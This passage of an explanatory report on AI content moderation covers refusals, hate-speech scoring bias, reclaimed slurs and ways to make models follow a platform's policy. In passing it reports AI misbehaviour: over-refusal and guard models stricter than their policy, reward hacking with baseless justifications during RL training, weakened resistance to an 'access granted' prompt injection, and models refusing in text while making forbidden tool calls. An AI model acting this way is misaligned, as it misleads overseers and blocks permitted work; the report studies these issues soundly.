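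Suppose 50 posts out of 1,000 break a platform's rules. A filter blocks the 10 worst, and the model catches 36 of the other 40. If the platform leaves the blocked posts out of the calculation, the model's recall is 90% (36 of 40). If it counts them as missed, recall is 72% (36 of 50), which is the right figure if blocked posts stay up. If the platform removes every blocked post, recall rises to 92% (46 of 50), but it also removes any harmless post that the filter blocks. *CRADLE Bench* handles this well by reporting Gemini's results both without the blocked items and with them counted as errors.

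Refusals can also hide unequal treatment. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, collected 720 answers from three small models to questions about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. They were studying bias in chatbots' answers, not moderation, but a moderator model that refuses posts about one group more often would cause the same difficulty. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused:

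| Questions about | American prompts refused | North Korean prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel about the person | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| What someone should do, such as offer help | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

An audit that deletes refusals misses this difference, but including them made the results more misleading. With refusals deleted, a Llama model judging which answers were biased flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, because the judge did not flag most polite refusals. The group that drew more refusals therefore appeared to be treated better. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group separately.

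Refusals have to be counted carefully. In the second set, the search for phrases such as "I can't" initially missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, Llama appeared to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the true ratio was 1.76.

Missing verdicts are not always concentrated among the worst posts. For one comparison, Patel and colleagues kept only the tweets for which every model gave a valid label. This removed 22% of the antisemitic tweets and 25% of the others, so the proportion of antisemitic tweets barely changed. The remaining tweets may still have been easier to classify than the ones removed.

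### Seven systems and the same hateful sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest comparison of how models score hate speech. The researchers gave seven systems over 1.3 million sentences built from templates. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and most added a call to exclude or harm the group. The groups ranged from religions and races to anti-vaxxers, and some of the names were slurs. The researchers also wrote positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms.

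Every group appears in the same hateful sentences, so if a system's average scores for two groups differ, the difference comes from the groups' names. The table shows these averages for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's discussion of Christians gives no figure for Mistral Large.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | – |
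| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Scores from different systems are hard to compare. A moderation service's score measures confidence that a text breaks a rule, Perspective scores toxicity, and the general models rated the sentences on a numerical scale. Mistral's 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42 therefore do not show that Mistral's service flags twice as many posts.

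Differences within one system are more informative than differences between systems. OpenAI's moderation service scored the same hostile sentences almost twice as high when they were about Christians as when they were about a political group. This gap fits OpenAI's definition of hate, which covers traits such as race, religion and disability but not political opinion. It is some of the best evidence here that a developer's written categories affect a verdict. A platform that protects people from abuse over their politics would need to know about this gap before relying on the service.

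The systems also differ in the score at which they label a sentence as hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes used the yes-or-no labels to estimate this threshold at about 0.40 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.63 for Mistral's, whatever the group. The general models' thresholds varied by group. Mistral Large began to flag at around 0.4 for Christians, but above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, however low the score.

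The models disagreed about whether some positive sentences were hate speech. Mistral's moderation service gave positive statements about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan hate speech scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. For sentences that called Black people great but used a slur to name them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Either could be correct, since a platform that bans slurs outright would want Claude's scores and one that bans only attacks would want OpenAI's.

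The researchers deliberately left any definition of hate speech out of their prompts to find out how each system understands the term. Their results therefore show what a model does when the policy gives no definition, but not that it would override a policy that gave a clear one. Mistral Large also often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its averages for those groups leave out an unknown number of sentences.

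### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group with affection or pride, which linguists call reclaiming it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether models recognise this. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word used against gay people, and the b-word used against women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% were reclaimed uses.

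Chance and Chang tested four guard models, four general models and the older Perspective API. Their audit has five layers:

- what the written policies say about reclaimed slurs
- which decisions the systems make
- how they explain those decisions
- how results differ between the three slurs
- whether definitions in the prompt change the results

Agreement with the community's labels was poor, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs combined. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems beat that, both when given definitions. Guard models as a group did no better than general ones.

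Meta's Llama Guard 3 was stricter on reclaimed slurs than its own written policy. The policy forbids content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics. A friendly use of a slur within the group it targets does neither, so it should pass. But Llama Guard 3 flagged many such uses, mostly as hate, and did so most often for the n-word and the f-word.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. That result is weaker evidence about its policy, because WildGuard is built to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and the posts were not requests. Chance and Chang treated a "harmful request" flag as a "derogatory" label to compare the systems.

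The human labellers also had an advantage, because they had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt for the models did not mention the author. A moderator who sees the n-word in a short post and knows nothing about the author has good reason to hesitate. The low agreement therefore reflects missing information as well as poor judgment, although real platforms often lack that information too.

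A second prompt added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume the author was a member of the group. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The models' explanations included more words from the prompt, such as "identity" and "camaraderie", and fewer details specific to each slur. "Reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

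The vocabulary is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a model that applied a definition correctly would also use its words. The changes in the labels are more informative. Four systems improved by 0.11 to 0.27 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, while two others, Llama 3 and WildChat, got worse. Definitions can therefore change decisions considerably.

Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a policy. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change amounted to raising the threshold for flagging both. This helped because ShieldGemma had been flagging too much, but a more lenient model will also miss more real abuse.

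The results for OpenAI's moderation service need particular caution. Chance and Chang report that it wrote explanations and responded to the prompt, but according to OpenAI's documentation, it returns only flags and scores. So at least some of those answers may have come from a different model.

### Partisan posts labelled neutral

A model can also describe a hostile or partisan post as more neutral than it is. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, drew on over 14,000 posts about Russia's war in Ukraine on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In earlier work they had asked GPT-3.5 to summarise the narratives in the posts and label each one pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. It labelled most of them neutral, but when the researchers and other experts read the material closely, they changed many of those labels to pro-Russian.

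Rogers and Zhang suspected that safety training was making the model avoid taking sides. To test this, they gave the same posts and prompt to four models with different levels of caution. They had already ranked the models by how often each refused to complete questions that invite stereotypes, such as "Why are older men". Meta's Llama-2 refused most often, followed by Mistral-7b, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 and Falcon-7b from the United Arab Emirates.

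All four models labelled most of the material neutral, and the most cautious model did so most often. Ranking the models by how often they gave neutral labels produced the same order as ranking them by how often they refused. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so the result is suggestive but not strong.

The small differences between the models are a bigger problem for the theory. Falcon-7b readily completed the stereotypes with offensive text, but it labelled nearly as much of the material neutral as Llama-2 did. If safety training were the main cause, Falcon-7b, which had so little of it, should have been much more willing to call a post pro-Russian.

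The instructions are another possible explanation. The prompt defined neutral material as factual updates that do not assign blame. One narrative was that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The experts called it pro-Russian, probably because of how such stories are used as propaganda, but a model following the prompt could reasonably call it neutral. The experts also started from GPT-3.5's labels and corrected those they thought wrong, so their labels were not an independent check on GPT-3.5.

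Some errors look more like confusion than caution. One narrative was about Russian forces capturing a Ukrainian who had insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother. The experts labelled it pro-Russian, as did Mistral and Qwen. Llama called it neutral, and Falcon called it pro-Ukrainian.

A platform that bans war propaganda would face the same problem, although a study of stance is not a test of moderation. If the model labels propaganda as neutral news, it will not apply the platform's rule to it, however clearly the rule is written.

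### Are the output rules the cause?

When a post is blocked, the cause is usually clear because the vendor returns an error message describing the content as prohibited or high-risk. A written refusal is nearly as easy to trace. Thresholds and neutral labels have at least three possible explanations besides the developer's rules: the model's training data, its reliance on particular words, and a policy that leaves the question open.

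Researchers have sometimes blamed safety training too quickly. Yang (2024), in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, found that a hate-speech classifier did well on long comments but missed short, obvious racial slurs. Yang attributed this to the safety training of the underlying Mistral model. The main evidence was that a chat version of Mistral, when asked for the most offensive slur against Black people, answered "N-word". But a model that avoids writing a slur may still recognise it. Yang also acknowledged that a later stage of training, with few toxic examples, could have caused the problem.

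Safety training has been used to explain why models flag too much, miss obvious slurs and call propaganda neutral. It could cause all three in different models, but an explanation used for opposite errors needs a direct test.

In *Profanity as a cue*, a Japanese study published in March 2026, Ye, Song and colleagues tested how much models rely on particular words by hiding swear words in some sentences and adding them to others, changing nothing else. A harmless sentence such as "The train is late again" stays harmless with a swear word in it, but the general models became much more likely to call harmless sentences hateful once the researchers added swearing. Larger models were affected more. A model that flags a friendly post that contains swearing may therefore have learned a crude association between swearing and hate, and its developer's rules about what it may say need not be involved.

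Llama Guard 3 did better than the general models on harmless sentences that contained swearing. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in safety classification, and the study tested both, so comparing them can help show whether that training caused the difference. The training seems to have made the model less likely to flag harmless posts, and Ye and colleagues credit it for the result. But when they hid the swear words in hateful sentences, four of the nine other set-ups lost less accuracy than Llama Guard 3.

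This is consistent with its poor results on reclaimed slurs. Slurs refer to a group and general swear words do not, so a model can learn to ignore swear words and still overreact to slurs. Llama Guard 3's good result shows that training a model to classify harmful text can help, but it does not show how training a model not to write such text affects its verdicts.

*Alignment Inertia* (2026) tests models on hate speech under two policies, as an adult site could do with explicit stories. The permissive policy removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people, while the strict one removes anything disrespectful and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." This test avoids comparing unlike models. But if a model removes a crude post under both policies, the cause could still be either the developer's output rules or the model's association of certain words with hate.

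To isolate the effect of the output rules, a developer would have to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learned the rules. Both copies would then judge the same posts under the same detailed policy, and any consistent difference in their verdicts would come from the rules. None of the studies described here did this, and outsiders can do it only with open models.

The figures on thresholds and neutral labels come mostly from older systems: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama-2, Qwen-1.5 and Gemma 2, which newer versions have replaced, and Perspective, which Google is retiring. The figures may therefore not hold for GPT-6 or the current Claude models. They remain relevant to platforms that run their own copies of older open models, because a downloaded model does not change when its developer releases a new one.

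## Can a model be made to apply the platform's rules instead of its own?

A model can mostly be made to apply the platform's rules when they are close to its own. The simplest method is to write the policy in more detail. General models given a detailed policy have found far more violating posts than the moderation system Bluesky runs. A platform can also show the model past decisions, use a model trained to follow whatever policy it receives, or add a short guide to the cases the model gets wrong. Researchers have hardly tested these methods on the hard case, where a platform permits what the model's developer discourages.

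*Steerability* is how much a model's verdicts change when the policy changes. It differs from accuracy because a model whose default verdicts happen to match a platform's policy will score well without following the policy, and will give the same verdicts under another platform's different rules. Most studies measure accuracy under a single policy, which is only indirect evidence of steerability.

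### Writing the policy out in full

ModerationBench, the test set used in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, has four groups of 1,000 Bluesky posts from 2025. Many of the posts include images.

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Violating, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn from everything on the site | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts Bluesky had labelled, spread over nine labels | 83.7% |
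| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified news, science, academic, government and non-profit accounts | 0% |

A post counts as "violating" here if it should carry one of Bluesky's labels, such as nudity or rudeness. A label might do no more than put a warning in front of the post. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed well (kappa 0.81), but they were not professional moderators, and they saw each post without the conversation around it.

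The researchers gave the models Bluesky's policy in up to three parts: short definitions of the labels (242 words), the reasons behind the rules (1,574 words), and details of what each label covers and exempts (1,198 words). The definition of "rude" covers crude language, but the details exempt crude language about a situation or an object. The woman's screenshot of a threat needs a similar exemption, because a ban on threats alone doesn't specify how to treat a threat that someone shows to warn others.

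With the definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging and improved the models' scores by up to 25%. Adding the reasons helped less consistently. Bluesky does not publish the instructions its human moderators use, so the researchers produced some of the detail themselves by adapting the documentation for Hive's image classifier and having Claude Sonnet draft the policy points.

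The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. Every randomly sampled post that Bluesky's system flagged was a violation, but the system found only 12% of the violations. The plain average of 1.00 and 0.12 is 0.56, while the F1 is 0.22.

| Random posts, full policy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
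|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times Bluesky's, but F1 counts a wrong flag and a missed violation equally. Almost half of the posts Gemini flagged were permitted, so a platform that removes posts automatically might reasonably prefer Bluesky's cautious system. The random group also contained only about 27 violating posts, of which Gemini found about 18 and Bluesky about three. A few posts either way could change the models' ranking.

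The near-moderated group has about 346 violating posts and gives firmer evidence. All four models found between 84% and 88% of them, and at least 72% of their flags were right. Bluesky scores zero on this group because the researchers picked posts it had not labelled, but the result shows that a model with a written policy can find much of what the site misses. None of the models flagged any safe posts. Gemini refused at most 0.7% of the posts in any group, and the open models never refused.

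### A guard model that keeps to its own list

The same researchers tested Llama Guard 4, a guard model that Meta trained on its own list of harms. They ran it once with Meta's list and once with Bluesky's policy instead. They then compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta made it from.

| | F1 on random posts | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 with Meta's list | 0.14 | 15.3% |
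| Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout with Bluesky's policy | 0.44 | 2.0% |

Llama Guard performed better when given Bluesky's policy, but still worse than Scout, the general model. Excess strictness cannot fully explain the gap, because even with Bluesky's policy Llama Guard found only 61% of the violating posts in the moderated group, compared with 96% for Scout. It also flagged harmless posts, and both errors would be expected from a model still partly applying Meta's harm categories.

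This comparison is close to a before-and-after test of whether a developer's rules persist when a platform supplies different ones. Llama Guard and Scout are related models that judged the same posts, and Llama Guard, which had extra training on the developer's list, followed the platform's policy less well. Llama Guard is also far smaller than Scout, which could explain part of the gap. The result isn't direct evidence about rules for what a model itself writes, because the extra training taught Llama Guard to classify harm rather than to avoid writing harmful text.

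Shieldstral, a guard model from the French company Mistral, should be easier to steer because Mistral trained it to accept different policies. It flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13 on them, against 0.35 for a general Mistral model. The comparison may have been unfair. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per label, and flagged the post if any answer scored above 0.5, so every post had ten chances of a false alarm. A higher threshold might have prevented many false alarms. The general model was also about eight times larger.

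### Past decisions as examples

A platform can show the model how it has applied its rules instead of explaining them. ModerationBench gave each model only the short definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, and ten safe posts. The examples were random posts, the most typical posts for each label, or the posts most similar to the one under review.

Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59 on the random posts, about the same as with the full written policy, while Gemma 4 fell from 0.52 with the policy to 0.47 with the examples. The examples most similar to the post being judged worked worst. They raised the average false-positive rate from 13.6% to 28.7%, and many of the extra errors were harmless posts labelled rude. This is probably because a harmless post then appears among violating posts that look like it, and the model copies their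 label.

Using examples is also slower and more expensive, because the model has to process the extra posts and pictures each time. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower than with the full policy, and the commercial models cost roughly three times as much. Examples can also pass on a platform's mistakes. People judged that about one in six of the posts in the moderated group should not have had a label.

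In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, present CaseLaw, a system that bases its verdicts on past decisions instead of the model's judgment. A language model first reduces each post to a fixed form: the riskiest phrases word for word, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. Software turns this form into a list of numbers and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions. The post gets the most common label among the cases that are similar enough to it. If none are, the post goes to a person.

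The team tested CaseLaw on posts that may stir up hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
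| Class-RAG, a trained model that also sees similar cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Model with the written policy only | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw's performance barely dropped after the policy change, but human moderators had relabelled the affected cases in its library, while the trained model apparently kept what it had learned under the old policy. Retraining that model on the new labels would have made the comparison fairer. The method also gives up the main advantage of policy-as-prompt, which is that a moderator can edit the prompt in a minute. A platform with a case library has to wait until people have relabelled the cases that a new rule affects.

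CaseLaw reaches its verdict by counting votes, so a moral objection cannot block the verdict. A developer's rules could still influence which phrases the language model extracts from a post, and any phrase it omits cannot affect the vote. Xiaohongshu trained its own extractor on 100,000 annotated posts. When Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol instead, the five closest cases changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of the rest. The closest cases never changed with Xiaohongshu's extractor.

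### Training a model to follow any policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, and OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares both with the original gpt-oss models.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
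| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column is the most relevant to steerability, because a model that applies one general idea of harm under every policy will fail that test. Extra training raised the larger model's score on it by about 14 points, and its scores on the other tests by two or three. This suggests that the training mainly taught the model to tell policies apart.

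The test is severe, so a score of 46% is less poor for a moderator than it looks. If each item had five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI has not published the number of policies or their text, so it is unclear whether any of them permitted something that OpenAI's own rules discourage.

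OpenAI advises against using the models as chatbots. When it tested them that way, they were somewhat less safe than the originals on several subjects. In difficult conversations about suicidal intent, for example, 86% of the larger model's replies were safe, compared with 95% of its original's.

OpenAI trained the models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, so a platform's policy should outrank a post that arrives as a user message. One of these chat tests measured how often the models resisted a user message that tried to make them say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time, down from 78% before the extra training, and the smaller one 51%, down from 64%. OpenAI does not know why the scores fell. A platform should therefore test either model on posts that contain instructions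 before relying on it.

OpenAI tested the model in 14 languages, but it used general-knowledge questions in a chat, not moderation tasks. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material that reflects neither OpenAI's policies nor the one the platform supplied, so a moderator who reads the reasoning to check a verdict may find a made-up rule.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

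A platform that can train its own model has another option. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, applied this to three moderation tasks at Meta. They define the task as estimating a probability:

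P(y = 1 | q), where q = instruction + policy + content

Here y = 1 means "violating", and the vertical bar means "given". The model labels content as violating if the probability reaches a threshold, which the platform sets according to how many wrong flags it will accept. Because q includes the policy, the same post can have a different probability on each platform. An explicit story should score near 1 under a children's forum's policy and near 0 under an adult site's. If the two scores are almost equal, the policy has no effect on the verdict, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

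A model that reasons before it answers complicates the calculation. By the time it reaches the label, its reasoning has usually settled the matter, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline post. The threshold then has little to work with. The solution is to average over different lines of reasoning, r:

P(y | q) = sum over r of P(y | r, q) × P(r | q)

The model judges the post several times and the system averages the probabilities. If the model concludes "violating" in three of four attempts, the average is about 0.75 and the platform can treat the post as uncertain. On one task this raised recall at 90% precision by up to five percentage points, with little benefit beyond four attempts. On another task the team had the model make a first decision, answer some narrower questions about the evidence and then decide again, which raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

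Reinforcement learning on a few hundred expert decisions often worked as well as ordinary training on tens of thousands. In one experiment, using only the 61 posts on which an untrained model gave inconsistent answers worked as well as using all 677. Needing fewer labels saves considerable time at Meta, where new expert reviewers train for a couple of months and then produce a few hundred labels a week.

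The reward has to cover more than the label. When the team rewarded only correct labels, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless. The model also learned to write plausible justifications for the expected label that had no basis in the policy. The team added rewards for format, length and sound reasoning, which either a person or another model judged. On one task, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

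These results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to apply a particular policy well. Liu and colleagues did not report how a trained model performed under a different policy, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to apply policies in general or only the three it was trained on.

### Learned decision guides

A policy usually omits the small rules that moderators develop for recurring cases. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes LEDGER, a method that derives these rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples and adds them to the prompt without changing the policy text or the moderator model.

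The moderator model first judges the examples using the policy alone. A stronger model then reviews the moderator's mistakes and writes a guide of about ten rules. The guide lists exceptions before prohibitions, and every rule includes the conditions under which it does not apply. The moderator model judges the examples again and names the rule it used each time. LEDGER counts how many verdicts each rule corrected and how many it made wrong, then keeps the reliable rules, rewrites the weak ones and deletes those the model never uses.

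The order of the rules and the limits on each one matter a great deal. On 500 posts from HateXplain, a public collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, a plain list of rules corrected 89 verdicts but made 96 correct ones wrong. LEDGER's guide corrected 79 and made 37 wrong. Plain lists fail because a rule written to fix one mistake also matches posts that the model was already judging correctly.

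| Test | Average F1, policy only | Average F1, with guide | Wrong hate-speech labels, policy only | Wrong hate-speech labels, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 58.9% | 68.4% | 40.9% | 16.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 69.5% | 73.7% | 7.4% | 18.5% |

The last two columns cover only posts that mention a protected group and are not hateful. The improvement is large on HateXplain. On Social Bias Frames, a collection with many jokes that rely on stereotypes, the model had been missing hate speech, and the guide made it flag posts more readily. As a result, it mislabeled five of the 27 non-hateful posts, up from two. When the researchers set the method to allow no increase in such errors during training, the model did slightly worse overall with the guide than without one. The largest reported gain, 11 points, came from a test on unfair clauses in consumer contracts, not from moderation.

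Under one rule in the HateXplain guide, the model should allow reclaimed terms in friendly conversation within a group, unless the post expresses hostility. On the training examples, the rule corrected 15 verdicts and made 10 correct ones wrong, a modest gain. Putting a definition in the prompt has had mixed results on this problem. It made Google's ShieldGemma more lenient towards real abuse as well as reclaimed slurs.

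The guides also work on models that played no part in writing them. The same HateXplain guide raised the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from 52.9% to 67.9%. The rules therefore seem to contain information about how people applied the policy, not just corrections for one model's quirks.

That information can depart from the policy. The HateXplain policy counts content that demeans people for a protected characteristic as hate speech, but a learned rule classes "cultural or socioeconomic stereotyping" of migrants as merely offensive if it includes no incitement, severe slurs or claims that they are subhuman. The people who labelled the examples may well have drawn the line there. The rule therefore narrows the policy in practice without changing its text. Badhe and Tiwari recommend that experts and affected groups review a guide before a platform uses it, and this rule is a good reason to do so.

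### Can a prompt capture a community's judgment?

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that communities settle what their rules mean partly through deliberation and appeals. This objection applies however detailed the prompt is. Anna Neumann and colleagues add that if a model makes the decisions, volunteer moderators lose the practice that made them good at the job. Communities may also start writing their rules for the model instead of for their members. And a model cannot answer for a bad decision, so Neumann and colleagues would let it assist people but not replace them.

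Much of what a short policy leaves out can be written down, since a thousand words of detail halved the flagging on Bluesky. A model can learn still more from a few hundred decisions. The claim that a prompt cannot convey context and unwritten custom is therefore too strong for most verdicts.

But the gains from examples, guides and training all depended on human decisions. The guides needed labelled posts, CaseLaw needed a library of 40,000 cases, and Meta's training needed experts. If a community stops deciding cases, these methods get no new examples. The scores also measure agreement with researchers, paid moderators or other outside labellers, and no community was asked in any of the tests whether it accepted the verdicts.

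Some posts may have no agreed label for a model to learn. In ModerationBench, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes gave different labels under the same full policy. One post told Christ, and the reader, to perform a crude sexual act. Gemma labeled it intolerance because it targeted Christians, and Qwen labeled it rude because of the language. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in such cases, but they often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.27). Someone with authority in the community has to settle these cases. A platform could find many of them by running two models and having people review the posts that the models label differently.

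### What a platform can buy today

The easiest option is to give a commercial general model a detailed policy. In the ModerationBench tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost about one cent per post with the full policy, and GPT-5.6 Terra about one and a half cents. Running Gemini on a million posts a day would cost around $10,000 daily, so most platforms would need a cheap filter to choose which posts to send to the model.

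A platform can also run an open model itself. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts per minute, each with text and an image, on a single high-end chip, so a million such posts a day would take about 15 chips. gpt-oss-safeguard is free to download but reads only text. Other software would have to extract the words from the woman's screenshot before the model could judge it, and the model would still miss anything else in the picture. Once a platform has a few hundred labelled posts, it can add a decision guide to any of these models at little cost. The guides Badhe and Tiwari tested added only 550 to 700 tokens, the word fragments vendors charge for, to each prompt.

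In all of these products, the platform can steer the model only within limits set by a developer. The vendor of a commercial model can block a post or forbid a use, and the vendor's instructions take priority over the platform's. An open model that a platform runs itself has no vendor filter, but it keeps the tendencies it learned in training, as Llama Guard's results show.

A platform has the most control over a model when its rules are roughly the same as the developer's, or stricter. Bluesky is a fairly easy case because its labels for pornography, self-harm and threats resemble the categories that AI developers use. An adult site can buy the same models and write an equally detailed policy, but there are no published figures on how often the models would follow it.

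## Does a model keep the rules by which it judges others?

Models often break the rules by which they judge others. In one test, models from three large developers judged that between 18% and 36% of their own answers broke their developer's rules. Those answers were failures under the model's own interpretation of the rules. A difference between what a model writes and what it allows others to write isn't always a fault, however, because a speaker and a moderator have different duties.

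Whether a model judges content consistently matters more to a platform than whether it follows the rules consistently itself. Models disagree about what a written rule means, and a single model can reverse its verdict on a rule when the prompt also contains other rules.

### Two kinds of mismatch

A model can write text that its own stated policy forbids. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 how it handles requests for religious proselytizing, and the model answered that it always refuses them. In a separate conversation, Mittal asked it for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as "the ultimate path to enlightenment", and it replied "Of course" and wrote one.

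A model can also refuse to write content that it would approve as harmless. For example, an adult site's moderator model might correctly label an explicit story "permitted" and then decline to write a similar one.

A single model can show both kinds of mismatch between its judgments and its answers. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B disguised harmful requests. In 21% of cases, the model recognised the request as harmful but still gave a harmful answer, and in 15% it judged the request harmless but gave a safe answer.

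### Stated rules and actual answers

Mittal compared four models' stated rules with their behavior. For each of 45 harm categories, the models answered five questions, such as when they refuse and whether a fictional setting makes a difference. They then received harmful requests in new conversations that did not mention those answers. The score is the average share of replies that matched the model's stated rule.

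| Model | Categories it said it always refuses | Replies that matched its stated rules | Harmful requests refused | Same requests refused after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 44% | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 55% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 29% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 25% | 56% | 19% |

The rewording included misspellings, dialect and translation into other languages, and it cut refusals sharply.

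DeepSeek and Llama scored badly partly because they stated stricter rules than they follow. A post promoting Hinduism is harmless on most sites, so the problem in that example is the rule DeepSeek stated. Mittal asked the models for precise, testable criteria, which may have made them more likely to overstate their strictness.

The score for o4-mini is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out 13 categories in which the model would not describe its policy. On hate speech, for example, its entire answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." If those categories count as zero, the score falls to 57%, about the same as GPT-4.1's. Microsoft's filter also blocked some requests before o4-mini could answer, and Mittal counted these as refusals by the model.

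Asking a model about its rules is a poor way to predict what it will do. The four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

Newer models break their developers' rules too. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested 16 models on tasks that their developers' usage policies prohibit in some respect. Every model did something its developer forbids, at rates ranging from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. Developers write these policies mainly for their customers, so the customer who set the task would share the blame.

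A model can even refuse a request in words while carrying it out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models that could act through software tools. Even when the instructions stressed safety, it found 219 cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its text but made the forbidden tool call. A moderator model that can delete posts could fail similarly, by saying a post is allowed while deleting it.

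### How SpecEval tests a developer's own model

Mittal's test compares a model's description of its rules with its behaviour. A developer's published rules allow a stronger test, because the model can also judge whether its own answers follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests for this *three-way consistency*, which is agreement between the developer's written rules, its model's answers and the model's own judgment of those answers.

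They first split each developer's document into separate statements. One statement from OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, asks models to be "rationally optimistic".

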